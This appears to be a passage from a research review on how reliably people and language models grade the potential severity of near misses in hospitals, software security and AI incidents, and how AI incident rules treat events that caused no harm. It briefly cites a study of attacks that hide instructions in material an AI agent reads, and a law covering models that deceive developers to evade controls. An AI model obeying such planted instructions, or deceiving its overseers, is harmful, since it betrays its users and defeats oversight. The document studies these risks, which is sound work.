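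The ICC depends on the events as well as the graders. If the variance between events is 4 and the other two terms add up to 4, the ICC is 0.5. If the same people grade a more uniform set of events just as carefully, so that the variance between events is 1 and the other terms still add up to 4, the ICC falls to 0.2. A rule that pushes most events towards the top of the scale can therefore lower the ICC by giving them similar grades.

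Researchers also set different thresholds for acceptable agreement. Holmström, Järvinen and colleagues (2018), in *Inter-rater reliability of medication error classification*, accepted any kappa of at least 0.41. Klaus Krippendorff recommends drawing firm conclusions only when alpha is above 0.80.

### Close calls and medication errors

*Inter-Observer Agreement Among Medical Professionals in Critical Care of Neonates and Children* (Tourgeman-Bashkin, Shinar and colleagues, 2010) is the most direct test of grading near misses. Engineering students recorded 114 "almost adverse events" in two intensive care units for newborns and children. Five senior staff from each unit then independently rated how severe each event could have been, on a three-point scale. Kappa was below 0.3 in both units, although nurses agreed significantly more than physicians. If the three grades were equally common,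 a kappa of 0.3 would mean that two graders chose the same grade only 53% of the time.

In *Inter- and intra-rater reliability for classification of medication related events*, three health professionals reviewed suspected drug problems among children in hospital. They agreed well on whether a drug had injured a child (κ = 0.73), but poorly on whether an event was a potential injury (κ = 0.20, with an interval that reaches zero). They then rated the seriousness of the actual and potential injuries together on a seven-point scale, with kappas from 0.06 to 0.34. When the researchers merged the seven grades into "serious" and "not serious", kappa rose to 0.50, but a hospital can't use two grades to decide which of its serious close calls to investigate first.

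Averaging several judges' scores gives the most encouraging result. In *A validated, reliable method of scoring the severity of medication errors*, Dean and Barber (1999) asked 30 professionals from four British hospitals to score the potential harm of 50 errors from 0 (no effect) to 10 (death). Most of the variation in scores came from real differences between the errors. Dean and Barber wanted a reliability coefficient, comparable to an ICC, of more than 0.8, and calculated that this would require averaging at least four judges' scores. The judges' professions made no difference. A Brazilian study, *Validation of a method to assess the severity of medication administration errors*, repeated the method and found that three judges were enough.

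These results say less for a single judge. If one judge's reliability is R, the average of k judges has a reliability of:

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

R must be between about 0.50 and 0.57 for four judges to be enough and three too few. Nearly half the variation in one judge's scores would then come from something other than differences between the errors. The errors in Dean and Barber's study may also have varied more than a typical batch of near misses, since their scale ran from no effect to death.

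In *Medication errors*, Williams and Ashcroft (2009) tested the severity scale that England and Wales used for national incident reports. Ten each of doctors, nurses, pharmacists and pharmacy technicians at one hospital graded nine written scenarios twice. Pharmacy technicians averaged 25 points and nurses 23.6, while doctors and pharmacists both averaged 19.4. If these are totals for all nine scenarios, nurses graded each one about half a point higher than doctors did. Ratings also varied widely within professions, and the same people gave different grades the second time. Their summary gives no kappa and leaves unclear whether the staff were grading actual or potential harm.

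### Whether actual harm is easier to grade

Graders disagree even about injuries that happened, which they don't have to imagine. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has a scale for grading such injuries. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) describes two surveys of safety managers, one for each version of the scale. Kappa was 0.51 for the first version and 0.47 for the second, or 0.58 among more experienced graders. In three of nine scenarios, fewer than 60% of the managers chose the same grade. With the second version, they had trouble telling moderate harm from mild or severe harm.

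*Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events* reports another test of the AHRQ scale, in which nine trained clinicians graded 400 cases. They agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm. Kappa was again 0.51, but this was a "free-marginal" kappa, which assumes that someone guessing would use every grade equally often. For the two managers with 92% agreement, that version of kappa would be 0.84 instead of 0.16. Kappas from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers calculated them the same way.

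In other studies, agreement about actual harm ranged from poor to good. In *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery*, four reviewers of spine operations reached an ICC of 0.74 for severity. But in *Development of a neonatal adverse event severity scale*, observers who graded harm to newborns using general criteria had a kappa of only 0.23. *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system* (Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston, 2015) also found relatively poor agreement among nurses.

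On balance, these figures are somewhat higher than those for potential harm, but the studies used different events, scales and graders. Thompson's (2022) dissertation, *Professionals' Perceptions of Harm Arising from Medication Safety Incidents*, however, compared the two directly. In it, 89 health professionals graded the actual and potential harm in five scenarios, and within professions their grades varied more for actual harm than for potential harm. Thompson suggests that potential harm may be easier to grade because people look at it through a "worst-case-scenario lens".

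That explanation is plausible, but it might mean the grades are less useful. If every grader chose death for every scenario, the grades couldn't be used to rank the scenarios, and kappa would be undefined because observed and expected agreement would both be 100%. Five scenarios are also too few to show whether people grade imagined harm less consistently than real harm.

### Software vulnerabilities

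Computer security has a much larger system for grading harm that may never happen. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws by what an attacker could do with them. The grader answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker could reach the flaw over a network, whether a user would have to do something first, and how much confidential information the attacker could get. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 or above are critical.

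Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who used version 3.1 of the system. They answered three of the questions inconsistently, including whether the attack requires a user to do something, even for very common types of flaw. One such type is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. In a typical case, the formula gives 6.1 if the visitor first has to click on something and 7.2 if not, so a different answer to this one question changes the severity from medium to high.

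Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed a severity rating. Wunder and colleagues had planned for each person in the main survey to score four flaws. If the 68% changed at least one of four ratings, and each rating was equally likely to change independently of the others, about one rating in four changed. Some of the disagreement between graders may therefore arise because individual graders are inconsistent.

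Wunder and colleagues summarise an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, which found that 38% of evaluations differed in severity from the scores in the US National Vulnerability Database. Wunder and colleagues themselves found that correct scoring had more to do with problems in the scoring system's questions than with the graders' work experience or knowledge of its documents.

CVSS shows that a formula can't make grades consistent if graders give it different answers, but recording those answers makes disagreements easier to find. Two CVSS users can see that they disagree about whether a victim has to click, while two nurses who rate a close call 4 and 8 out of 10 may not know why they differ. In the survey, 85% of participants considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% found it useful.

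### Tests involving AI

No published study appears to have tested whether people or language models agree on the potential severity of AI near misses, but several cover part of the problem.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. When a report didn't confirm whether the harm had fully occurred, the researchers could flag a plausible worst case. Two researchers independently coded a random sample of 150 incidents, and their agreement on this flag had a kappa of 0.58. They agreed better on the category of harm (α = 0.73). The flag is a yes-or-no judgment, so its kappa doesn't show whether they would have agreed on how bad the worst case was.

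*Farsight* (2024) collected 895 imagined harms from AI applications and randomly assigned each one to three of seven raters. The raters used a four-point scale to say how strongly they agreed with statements such as "this harm is severe", and each had to decide what "severe" meant. Agreement between raters was barely above chance, with an average weighted kappa of 0.09 for severity and 0.14 for likelihood.

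Clearer definitions may not be enough to make graders agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had a detailed description of every point on the five-point scales and a 90-minute group practice session. Even so, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for the severity of potential harm was only 0.186 for one rater and 0.406 for the average of all three.

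In interviews, the psychiatrists gave different reasons for their ratings. One mainly asked whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold response might stop a person from seeking help, and the third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. More practice might not resolve these differences. The psychiatrists' ratings for severity and likelihood were closely correlated (r = 0.914), which suggests that they were judging overall danger instead of estimating the two separately. In a risk matrix built from such ratings, likelihood would add little information beyond severity.

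Language models have agreed much better on a more factual task. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) graded tests in which an attacker hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, using a scale from 0, for no harmful effect, to 6, for a series of increasingly harmful actions. Three language models graded 188 of the tests, half of them harmless, and reached an alpha of 0.91. But they were grading what the agent did, so a harmful action that a control blocked gets a 1 whether the agent was trying to delete one of the user's drafts or share a confidential document with an outsider. The scale therefore can't rank near misses by how badly they could have ended.

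### What raises agreement

Averaging more graders makes the result more repeatable, but how many an organisation needs depends on how well they agree to begin with. The formula for averaged scores gives these reliabilities:

| Graders averaged | One grader's reliability is 0.186, as for the psychiatrists | One grader's reliability is 0.50, the low estimate for Dean and Barber's judges |
|---|---|---|
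| 1 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

A hospital could probably find four people to score its most difficult close calls, but not 18. Averages can also hide the reason for a disagreement. If one grader expects a close call to end harmlessly and scores it 0, while another expects a death and scores it 10, the average is 5, an outcome neither expects. The organisation should keep the individual scores, since a wide gap may be a reason to look into the event.

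Specific written criteria help a little. In *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale*, pairs of observers at four hospitals graded actual harm to newborns. Exact agreement rose from 56% to 63%, and the ICC from 0.66 to 0.69, when the scale described the grades for particular conditions. The improvement was statistically significant, but the observers still disagreed on more than a third of the grades.

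Holmström and colleagues achieved a larger improvement by working out where graders disagreed. When one researcher reclassified 288 Finnish medication errors, her kappa with the hospital staff who had originally classified them was acceptable for only 11 of 42 items, which did not include the effect on the patient. She and a second researcher also disagreed on some items at first. After they clarified the instructions and independently reviewed their own answers, their agreement was acceptable for 40 of 41 items. This may overstate the benefit of better instructions, because both were experienced researchers reviewing errors they had already classified. Many of the original reports also lacked details, which better instructions for graders can't fix.

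Organisations can also specify the scenario. The questionnaire *Scoring medication errors using a new system* asks judges to consider "a typical patient", because the descriptions don't include a full medical history. This should stop one judge from imagining a healthy adult and another a frail one. A credibility threshold or a fixed barrier list, like the one in the European aviation scheme, should help for the same reason. None of these studies tested such rules by comparing graders who had them with graders who didn't.

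### Agreement is not accuracy

Graders can agree on the wrong grade. In Owiredu-Ashley's tests, the three language models agreed closely, but they all gave a 4 to every series of escalating actions that should have scored 6. They noticed the worst single action but missed that the actions were worse in combination. There were only a few such cases, so the mistake hardly affected the alpha. Alpha can therefore be high even when graders fail completely on the rarest and most serious events.

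Owiredu-Ashley could find this mistake because a program had also graded the recorded actions using fixed rules. There is no such record for potential harm. Dean and Barber partly solved this problem by including 16 published errors with known patient outcomes, to check whether the judges' scores matched those outcomes. The Brazilian study did the same and found that they largely did. This supports using such scores for medication errors, though published cases may be worse than typical ones.

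Without known outcomes, it is hard to tell which grader is mistaken. In the study of 20 clinical facts, the language models rated seven as critical, and the clinician moved four of those down a grade. The models may have graded too severely, or the clinician too leniently. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study, discloses that the clinician was one of its authors and had written the grading rules. No second clinician graded the facts, and the first didn't grade them again later.

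### How to test the grading of AI near misses

A direct test could use about 60 real near misses involving AI agents, from trivial mistakes to events that experts believe could have caused a disaster. Each description should include the system's permissions and the barriers that remained. Where possible, it should leave out how the event ended, because knowing the outcome could bias the graders.

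The researchers could randomly assign at least 30 engineers and safety staff to three groups. The first would grade the worst credible outcome using their own idea of "credible". The second would get a credibility threshold and a fixed scenario, and the third would also get a list of barriers. Comparing the groups would show how much each addition helps. Everyone would write down the outcome they had in mind before grading it, so the researchers could tell whether people imagined different accidents or disagreed about how bad the same accident would be. Some participants should grade the events again several months later. Language models from several developers could grade the same events, with their results kept separate from the human ones.

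To check accuracy, the researchers could add incidents in which a similar action was not stopped and the damage is known. They should also publish how many events received each grade, since graders could agree almost perfectly by putting nearly every event in the top category.

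## How a harmless ending misleads

People who grade a near miss usually know that it hurt nobody. Knowing this can make the danger seem smaller than it was and the people involved seem more careful than they were, so the event may get too low a grade.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

*Outcome bias* means judging a decision or event by how it ended instead of by what people knew or risked at the time. *Hindsight bias* means overestimating how likely an outcome had seemed, after learning that it happened. Suppose a physician chooses an operation that kills 8% of patients, and the patient dies. Someone with hindsight bias would think the risk must have looked higher than 8%. Someone with outcome bias could accept the 8% figure and still think less of the decision because the patient died.

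Hindsight bias and outcome bias could both distort the grade of a near miss. After a colleague catches an overdose, hindsight bias could make the catch look almost certain, which would lower the grader's estimate of the chance of harm. Outcome bias could make the grader more lenient even if the estimate was right.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) isolated outcome bias by telling people the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the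 man died.

Across seven such pairs, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 points higher on average. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the comparisons, the unsuccessful one higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. The real effect may be larger, because each student saw both versions and many remembered their earlier answer. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but they still showed the bias.

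The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment, in which a man chose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated his decision 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. He received $200 either way, so people were also judging him by the result of a gamble he hadn't taken.

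Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 people said that the outcome should probably or definitely not count, and they too gave higher ratings on average after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

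This is good evidence that the effect is real, although the replication used a single scenario. Neither study included people who didn't learn the ending, so the results don't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them. This matters for near misses, which always end harmlessly. If only bad endings distort judgment, grades should be fair for near misses and too harsh for accidents.

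### Treating a near miss as a success

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study risk at Georgetown University, tested the effects of near misses directly in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008). They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. This is narrower than the hospital definition, since it would leave out an error that a reliable check was certain to catch.

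In one experiment, people judged the manager of a space mission more favourably when the mission had narrowly escaped failure than when it had failed. In another, participants planned the daily operations of a rover whose wheels could be damaged. Everyone saw the same failure data, but the group that also read a paragraph about earlier near misses took more risk.

Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the risk people feel from the risk they could calculate. A participant could know the calculated chance of failure and still feel safer after reading that earlier missions had survived. If managers in real organisations react the same way, a near miss could make an accident more likely, because they would leave the hazard in place and take more chances with it.

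Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found similar results for storms. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, people who had read about near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. Field evidence from the 1970s also suggests that people who escaped flood damage by luck later let their policies lapse.

### "It held" and "it almost failed"

Near misses can make people more careful or less careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, attribute the difference to how people interpret the event. In their studies of decisions about hurricanes, a cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk. People who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

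Both interpretations can fit the same facts. If a tree falls beside a house in a hurricane, the owner could say the house survived another storm, or that the tree missed the bedroom by a metre. A hospital could record the same error as "error intercepted, no harm" or "25 tablets in the cup, stopped by a supervisor who happened to look". The second wording could lead to a higher grade, although the patient was in the same danger.

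Visible damage also seems to affect how people respond to a near miss. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports an experiment in which people who read about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences took fewer precautions against a hurricane than people who read about one with obvious bad consequences or about no near miss at all. The first group was more optimistic, but its general willingness to take risks had not changed. This suggests that graders need to know how far an event progressed, especially if it did no visible damage.

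A committee may include people with both interpretations. An article on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, says researchers should study which view prevails when such people compare experiences. Until researchers have studied this, a hospital committee can't assume that discussing a near miss will correct the error.

*Interpreting Near Misses*, an article from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, calls the evidence that people find near misses reassuring "unequivocal". But *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) did not find that effect when people had money at stake and knew the odds. Its 160 participants faced a wheel with 18 fields, one of which cost them 18 units of experimental money, so insurance against a spin was worth 1 unit on average. A near-loss was a spin that stopped next to the losing field.

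When participants named a price for this insurance individually, near-losses had no significant effect. When they traded it with one another, buyers became more cautious after a near-loss, offering about 0.26 units more. Heinrich and colleagues suggest that buyers were reacting to what they expected others to do. They also cite an experiment by Wu and others in which people became more cautious if the wheel stopped just before the loss and less cautious if it stopped just after.

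These results limit the earlier findings but don't overturn them. The participants could see that a spin stopping beside the losing field had no bearing on the next spin. People in a hospital or on a space mission rarely know the odds, so they have more reason to treat a good ending as evidence about them, and more opportunity to read too much into it.

### Foam on the space shuttle

The best-known case is the loss of the space shuttle Columbia on 1 February 2003. Insulating foam hit the front edge of the left wing during launch, and the shuttle broke apart during reentry, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had noticed the strike during the mission and asked for better images. According to New Space Economy, a website about the space industry, managers dismissed the concern, partly because foam had struck on previous missions without incident.

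Each earlier strike had shown that foam could come loose and hit the shuttle, and that the shuttle could survive that particular strike. The managers gave too much weight to the survival. A small piece of foam hitting a sturdy surface is weak evidence of what a larger piece would do to the front edge of a wing.

NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986 when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Earlier flights had landed safely despite damage to the seals in these joints. The damage was a reason for concern regardless of how the flights ended, because the seals were supposed to hold the gas in. Someone who recorded only "landed safely" would have left out the most useful evidence.

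Repetition can make near misses look normal. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), the researcher Peter Madsen and his colleagues found that airlines paid attention to the types of near miss that had led to accidents, such as fires and ice on the wings. The airlines looked less closely at types that had not yet caused one, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have stopped. Madsen advises airlines to look for events they once considered unacceptable but now treat as normal.

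How an organisation is run can also affect what staff notice. Design World describes a study of NASA, co-authored by Madsen, which found that people recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when leaders stressed the importance of the project. A rise in reported near misses may therefore mean that staff are paying more attention, not that the work has become more dangerous.

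### What a near miss is evidence of

Learning from an outcome can be reasonable. Baron and Hershey compare it to drawing cards from a deck and putting each one back before the next draw. The draws help someone estimate how many cards are red, unless they already know that the deck is an ordinary one. Likewise, a harmless ending is informative if the grader doesn't know how often such events escalate.

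A near miss is evidence of two things: the hazard occurs, and something stopped it this time. They affect different parts of this equation:

accident rate = near-miss rate × chance of escalation

Strictly, the near-miss rate here should also include events that became accidents, but this doesn't change the count when there have been no accidents.

Suppose a hospital records 30 near misses of one type in a year and no accidents. Let p be the chance that such an event escalates. If the staff know nothing about p, they might start with a *uniform prior*, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The average is then 1/2. The probability of 30 harmless endings in a row is (1 − p)³⁰, which makes high values of p very unlikely. After n harmless endings and no accidents, the average estimate of p is:

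1 / (n + 2) = 1/32, or about 3%

If another 30 events occur next year, the expected number of accidents is 30 × 1/32, or about 0.94. The chance of at least one is only 49%, because the expected number also counts the possibility of several accidents in the same year. There is also a 5% chance that p is above 9%, which would mean nearly three accidents a year on average. The harmless endings greatly lower the estimate of p, but they don't show that the hospital is safe.

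The year's record could even be bad news overall. Suppose the staff had expected only one such event a year, with an even chance that it would escalate, which works out to half an accident a year. After the 30 near misses, they should think each event much less likely to escalate but expect almost twice as many accidents, because the events are 30 times as common as they thought. Someone who looks only at the harmless endings will notice that escalation is less likely than expected but miss how much more often the events happen.

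The same calculation applies to the shuttle. If 100 foam strikes had ended harmlessly and nobody knew anything else about the danger, the estimated chance of disaster at the next strike would be 1/102, or about 1%, and the chance of at least one disaster in the next 50 strikes would be 50/151, or about 33%. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but even a long record of harmless endings can leave a risk that few people would accept for a crew.

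### How much depends on the starting assumption

A hospital usually knows something about its barriers, so it shouldn't start by assuming that half of such errors could end in an accident. Suppose earlier tests suggest that the barriers let through about one error in 1,000. The hospital can include this simply by choosing a prior whose average is 1/m, where m is 1,000 in this example. After n harmless endings, the average becomes 1/(m + n). This formula uses a standard family of priors called beta distributions, and the uniform prior is the case where m is 2.

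| Average chance of escalation assumed at the start | After 30 harmless endings | Expected accidents in the next 30 events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (uniform prior) | 1 in 32 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 40 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 130 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,030 | 0.03 |

The hospital should expect about one accident in 34 years with the strongest barriers, and almost one a year with the uniform prior. The near misses are the same in every row, so most of the difference comes from what the staff knew or assumed beforehand. For strong barriers, 30 more successes hardly change the estimate.

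Under the uniform prior, a year without an accident gives an estimate of less than one accident for the next year, however many near misses the hospital records. This is because a larger number of harmless endings lowers p almost as fast as it raises the near-miss rate. If the hospital had recorded three near misses instead of 30, it would expect 0.6 accidents next year, and with 300 it would expect 0.99. A single year without an accident limits how high the accident rate is likely to be, but it can't show that accidents are rare. Ten years with a total of 300 near misses and no accidents would lower the estimate to about 0.1 accidents a year.

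These calculations assume that each event has the same chance of escalating and that the hospital hears about all of them. Neither is likely. The near misses may come from the day shift, when more people are there to notice a mistake, while the next error happens at night. The hospital may also hear mostly about the worse events, as may have happened with the nitroglycerin overdoses. Trivial and lethal dosing errors should have separate estimates of p, since the event that escalates into a death may be of a different type from the other 29.

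### When reassurance is justified

A near miss can be good evidence of safety if the barrier that stopped it was designed for that type of event, works independently of whatever caused it, and has passed tests under similar conditions. Suppose a nurse programs an infusion pump to give ten times the right dose, and the pump won't start because the dose is above the pharmacy's limit. The limit is there to catch this kind of error, and the nurse's mistake didn't affect it. If the hospital also tests the pumps regularly, staff have good reason to expect them to stop the next such error.

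The atropine syringe without a needle fails these conditions, because the missing needle was not a safeguard and another syringe in the same bag could have had a needle. The patient's escape is no reason to be confident that the next patient would be safe.

Some cases fall in between, such as when a colleague notices an overdose before it reaches the patient. The catch shows that a planned barrier worked if the hospital requires a second nurse to check every dose without seeing the first nurse's calculation, but if the colleague was only walking past, it shows how close the error came to the patient. The same person might do the same thing in both cases, so the report needs to record why the colleague was there.

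It takes more than a few successes to show that a barrier is reliable. A barrier that fails one time in ten still has a 4% chance of stopping 30 errors in a row. For one that fails one time in 100, that chance is 74%, and it drops to about 5% only for a run of 300. Tests can provide this many trials faster than real errors do, without putting patients at risk.

The last barrier's successes can also reveal failures of the earlier ones. If 30 overdoses reached the bedside nurse, who caught them all, the pharmacy's checks missed 30. Whether that is a poor record depends on how many errors the pharmacy stopped. If there were 60 errors in total, its checks failed half the time, but if there were 3,000, they failed one time in 100. The nurse did well in both cases, but the hospital should investigate the pharmacy's checks urgently in the first.

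### Imagining the disaster too vividly

A grader who tries hard not to be reassured can make the opposite mistake and grade an event too high because a disaster is easy to picture. People tend to judge an event likelier when examples come to mind easily, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. The Social Policy Institute at Washington University in St. Louis gives the example of air travel, which people may misjudge because accidents always make the headlines.

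Details can make a scenario more convincing while making it less likely. In an experiment published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance of a flood in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although any such flood caused by a Californian earthquake would also count as a flood in North America.

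Someone who imagines the worst credible outcome builds the same kind of scenario. If five things must go wrong, and each has an even chance given the ones before it, the probability of the whole sequence is about 3%. Each step seems plausible, so the grader may treat the disaster as plausible too. The worst-case rule makes this error more serious because the grade depends on that single sequence.

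The near-miss experiments give some indirect evidence of this error. In the insurance market, the odds did not justify the extra caution after a near-loss. If people are more cautious when told "it almost failed" than when told "it held", and the facts are the same, at least one group is misjudging the danger, possibly the cautious one. Neither experiment asked anyone to grade potential severity, so they don't show how much a vivid description would raise a grade.

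Graders may rate unfamiliar near misses too low and those that resemble famous accidents too high, so raising every near miss by one level would be a poor correction. A better precaution is to give graders a description that ends just before a barrier stopped the event, and ask them to write down each further step to the accident with its probability. They could then learn which barrier stopped the event and how often it had passed tests, and revise their probabilities only on the basis of that information.

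## What AI incident rules do with events that caused no harm

Aviation regulators and hospitals have written rules for grading events that caused no harm. The rules for AI incidents are newer, and most either leave such events out or include them without explaining how to grade them. The insulin error from the online pharmacy study is a useful test case. Claude added an extra bedtime dose to a patient's directions, and human reviewers caught it. Nobody was harmed, but a patient who took the extra dose could have been.

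### The OECD's definition of a hazard

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed common terms for governments to use. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an *AI incident* as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, their legal rights, critical infrastructure, the environment, communities or property. An *AI hazard* is an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

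A *serious AI hazard* could plausibly lead to a death, other serious harm, or a disaster a society might be unable to cope with. The OECD counts near misses as hazards, so the caught insulin error is a hazard, and a serious one if the dose could plausibly have killed the patient.

Other researchers use the words differently. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents and use "hazard" only for a condition of the system that could contribute to an incident. These definitions affect which events a dataset includes. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, follows the OECD's distinction and keeps only events in which harm occurred, so it would leave out the insulin error.

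Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched a public database for cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Of the 12 entries that fully matched, three were reports of safety tests and six described individuals who had harmed themselves, died by suicide or considered it, so the count of 12 doesn't show how many people were harmed.

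### What "could plausibly lead to" means

The OECD's phrase implies the worst credible outcome rule. The grader doesn't have to find the likeliest result, only decide whether a serious one is realistic enough. Let S be the severity of the harm that could follow. An event is then a serious hazard if:

P(S ≥ s) ≥ e

Here s is the mildest harm that counts as serious, and e is the lowest probability that counts as plausible. The OECD gives no number for e and lets each jurisdiction decide what is serious. Suppose the extra insulin had a 2% chance of killing the patient and was otherwise unlikely to do serious harm. The error would be a serious hazard if e were 1%, but an ordinary hazard if e were 5%.

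The probability threshold for "plausibly" can't be as high as 50%, because that would exclude many near misses that the OECD seems to want to include. It also can't be extremely low, or nearly every medical use of AI would count as a serious hazard, but that leaves a very wide range. In their note on near misses, Perset and Aranda drop the word "plausibly" and include any event that "could have led to an AI incident", which suggests a threshold near the low end.

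The probability also depends on what the grader counts as one event. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a death in any conversation. Few people would call a death plausible in a single conversation, but over a million independent conversations the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Both ways of counting fit the OECD's definition, which covers single events and series of events. Perset and Aranda also note that smaller hazards can add up to a serious one. The FAA avoids this ambiguity by giving likelihoods per flight hour. Mengesha and colleagues similarly suggest that analysts measuring AI harm should specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harm to count and over what period. A grader who did the same for a near miss would at least have to say whether the 2% applied to one patient or to everyone using the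 pharmacy.

The OECD's categories also don't distinguish between the most serious near misses. An event that caused harm can be an incident, a serious incident or a disaster, but one that only could have caused harm is either a hazard or a serious hazard. An error that could plausibly have killed one patient is a serious hazard, and so is one that could plausibly have overwhelmed a country's emergency services.

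### What companies have to report

The OECD's definitions don't oblige anyone to report anything. Under the EU's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, providers of "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that the EU considers a systemic risk must report them to the EU's AI Office. The Act's definition is similar to the OECD's for a serious AI incident. It covers an event that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, which excludes events that could have caused harm but didn't. The insulin error would not qualify, even if the Act covered the pharmacy's system, because nobody took the extra insulin.

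*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) identifies a partial exception. The definition includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and a company can breach an obligation before anyone can show an injury. But Gomez and colleagues doubt that companies can apply this part of the definition in practice, because a company would first have to list all the relevant obligations and work out what a breach of each would look like in its data.

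The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to collect and analyse data on their models after release, which could reveal near misses. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, the Code doesn't specify how to analyse the data, so two companies could treat the same near miss differently.

California's SB 53 applies only to developers of the most advanced models. It counts the theft of such a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to harm such as a death or injury. Gomez and colleagues found one trigger in the law that doesn't require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed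 or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

California therefore specifies an outcome for the grader to consider, but not a probability. Suppose a model's deception raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from one in 10 million to one in a million. Reviewers might disagree about whether the increase was material, because the chance rose tenfold but was still tiny.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both states' laws cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of developers. Gomez and colleagues reviewed the rules as of April 2026 and found no binding AI framework with a general duty to report near misses.

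One argument for mandatory reporting is that developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger before it does harm, and they have the least incentive to report it. Wei and Heim, who reviewed reporting in nine American industries, point out that people may not report voluntarily to a regulator that could fine them. They suggest separate systems for learning and for accountability, and note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

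The two arguments are compatible if the law requires companies to report only the most serious near misses and encourages them to report the rest voluntarily, much as the Institute of Medicine proposed for hospitals. But companies would then need a rule for deciding which near misses were serious enough that they had to report them.

### The escalation framework

Gomez and colleagues propose a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. An assessor considers eight criteria in order:

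1. **Causation:** If AI didn't contribute to the event, discard it.
2. **Scope:** If existing rules exclude the event, for example because it is military, discard it.
3. **Immediate escalation:** If AI helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone stole a model's weights, or the developer lost control, escalate the event whether or not it did harm.
4. **Pattern:** If recent incidents had the same root cause, assess them together.
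5. **Harm:** Identify the type of harm and decide whether it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic).
6. **Spread:** Decide whether containing the harm requires international coordination. If it does and the harm is severe, escalate.
7. **Irreversibility:** Decide whether permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. **Near miss:** If a narrowly averted incident revealed a failure that could affect other systems or countries, issue an alert.

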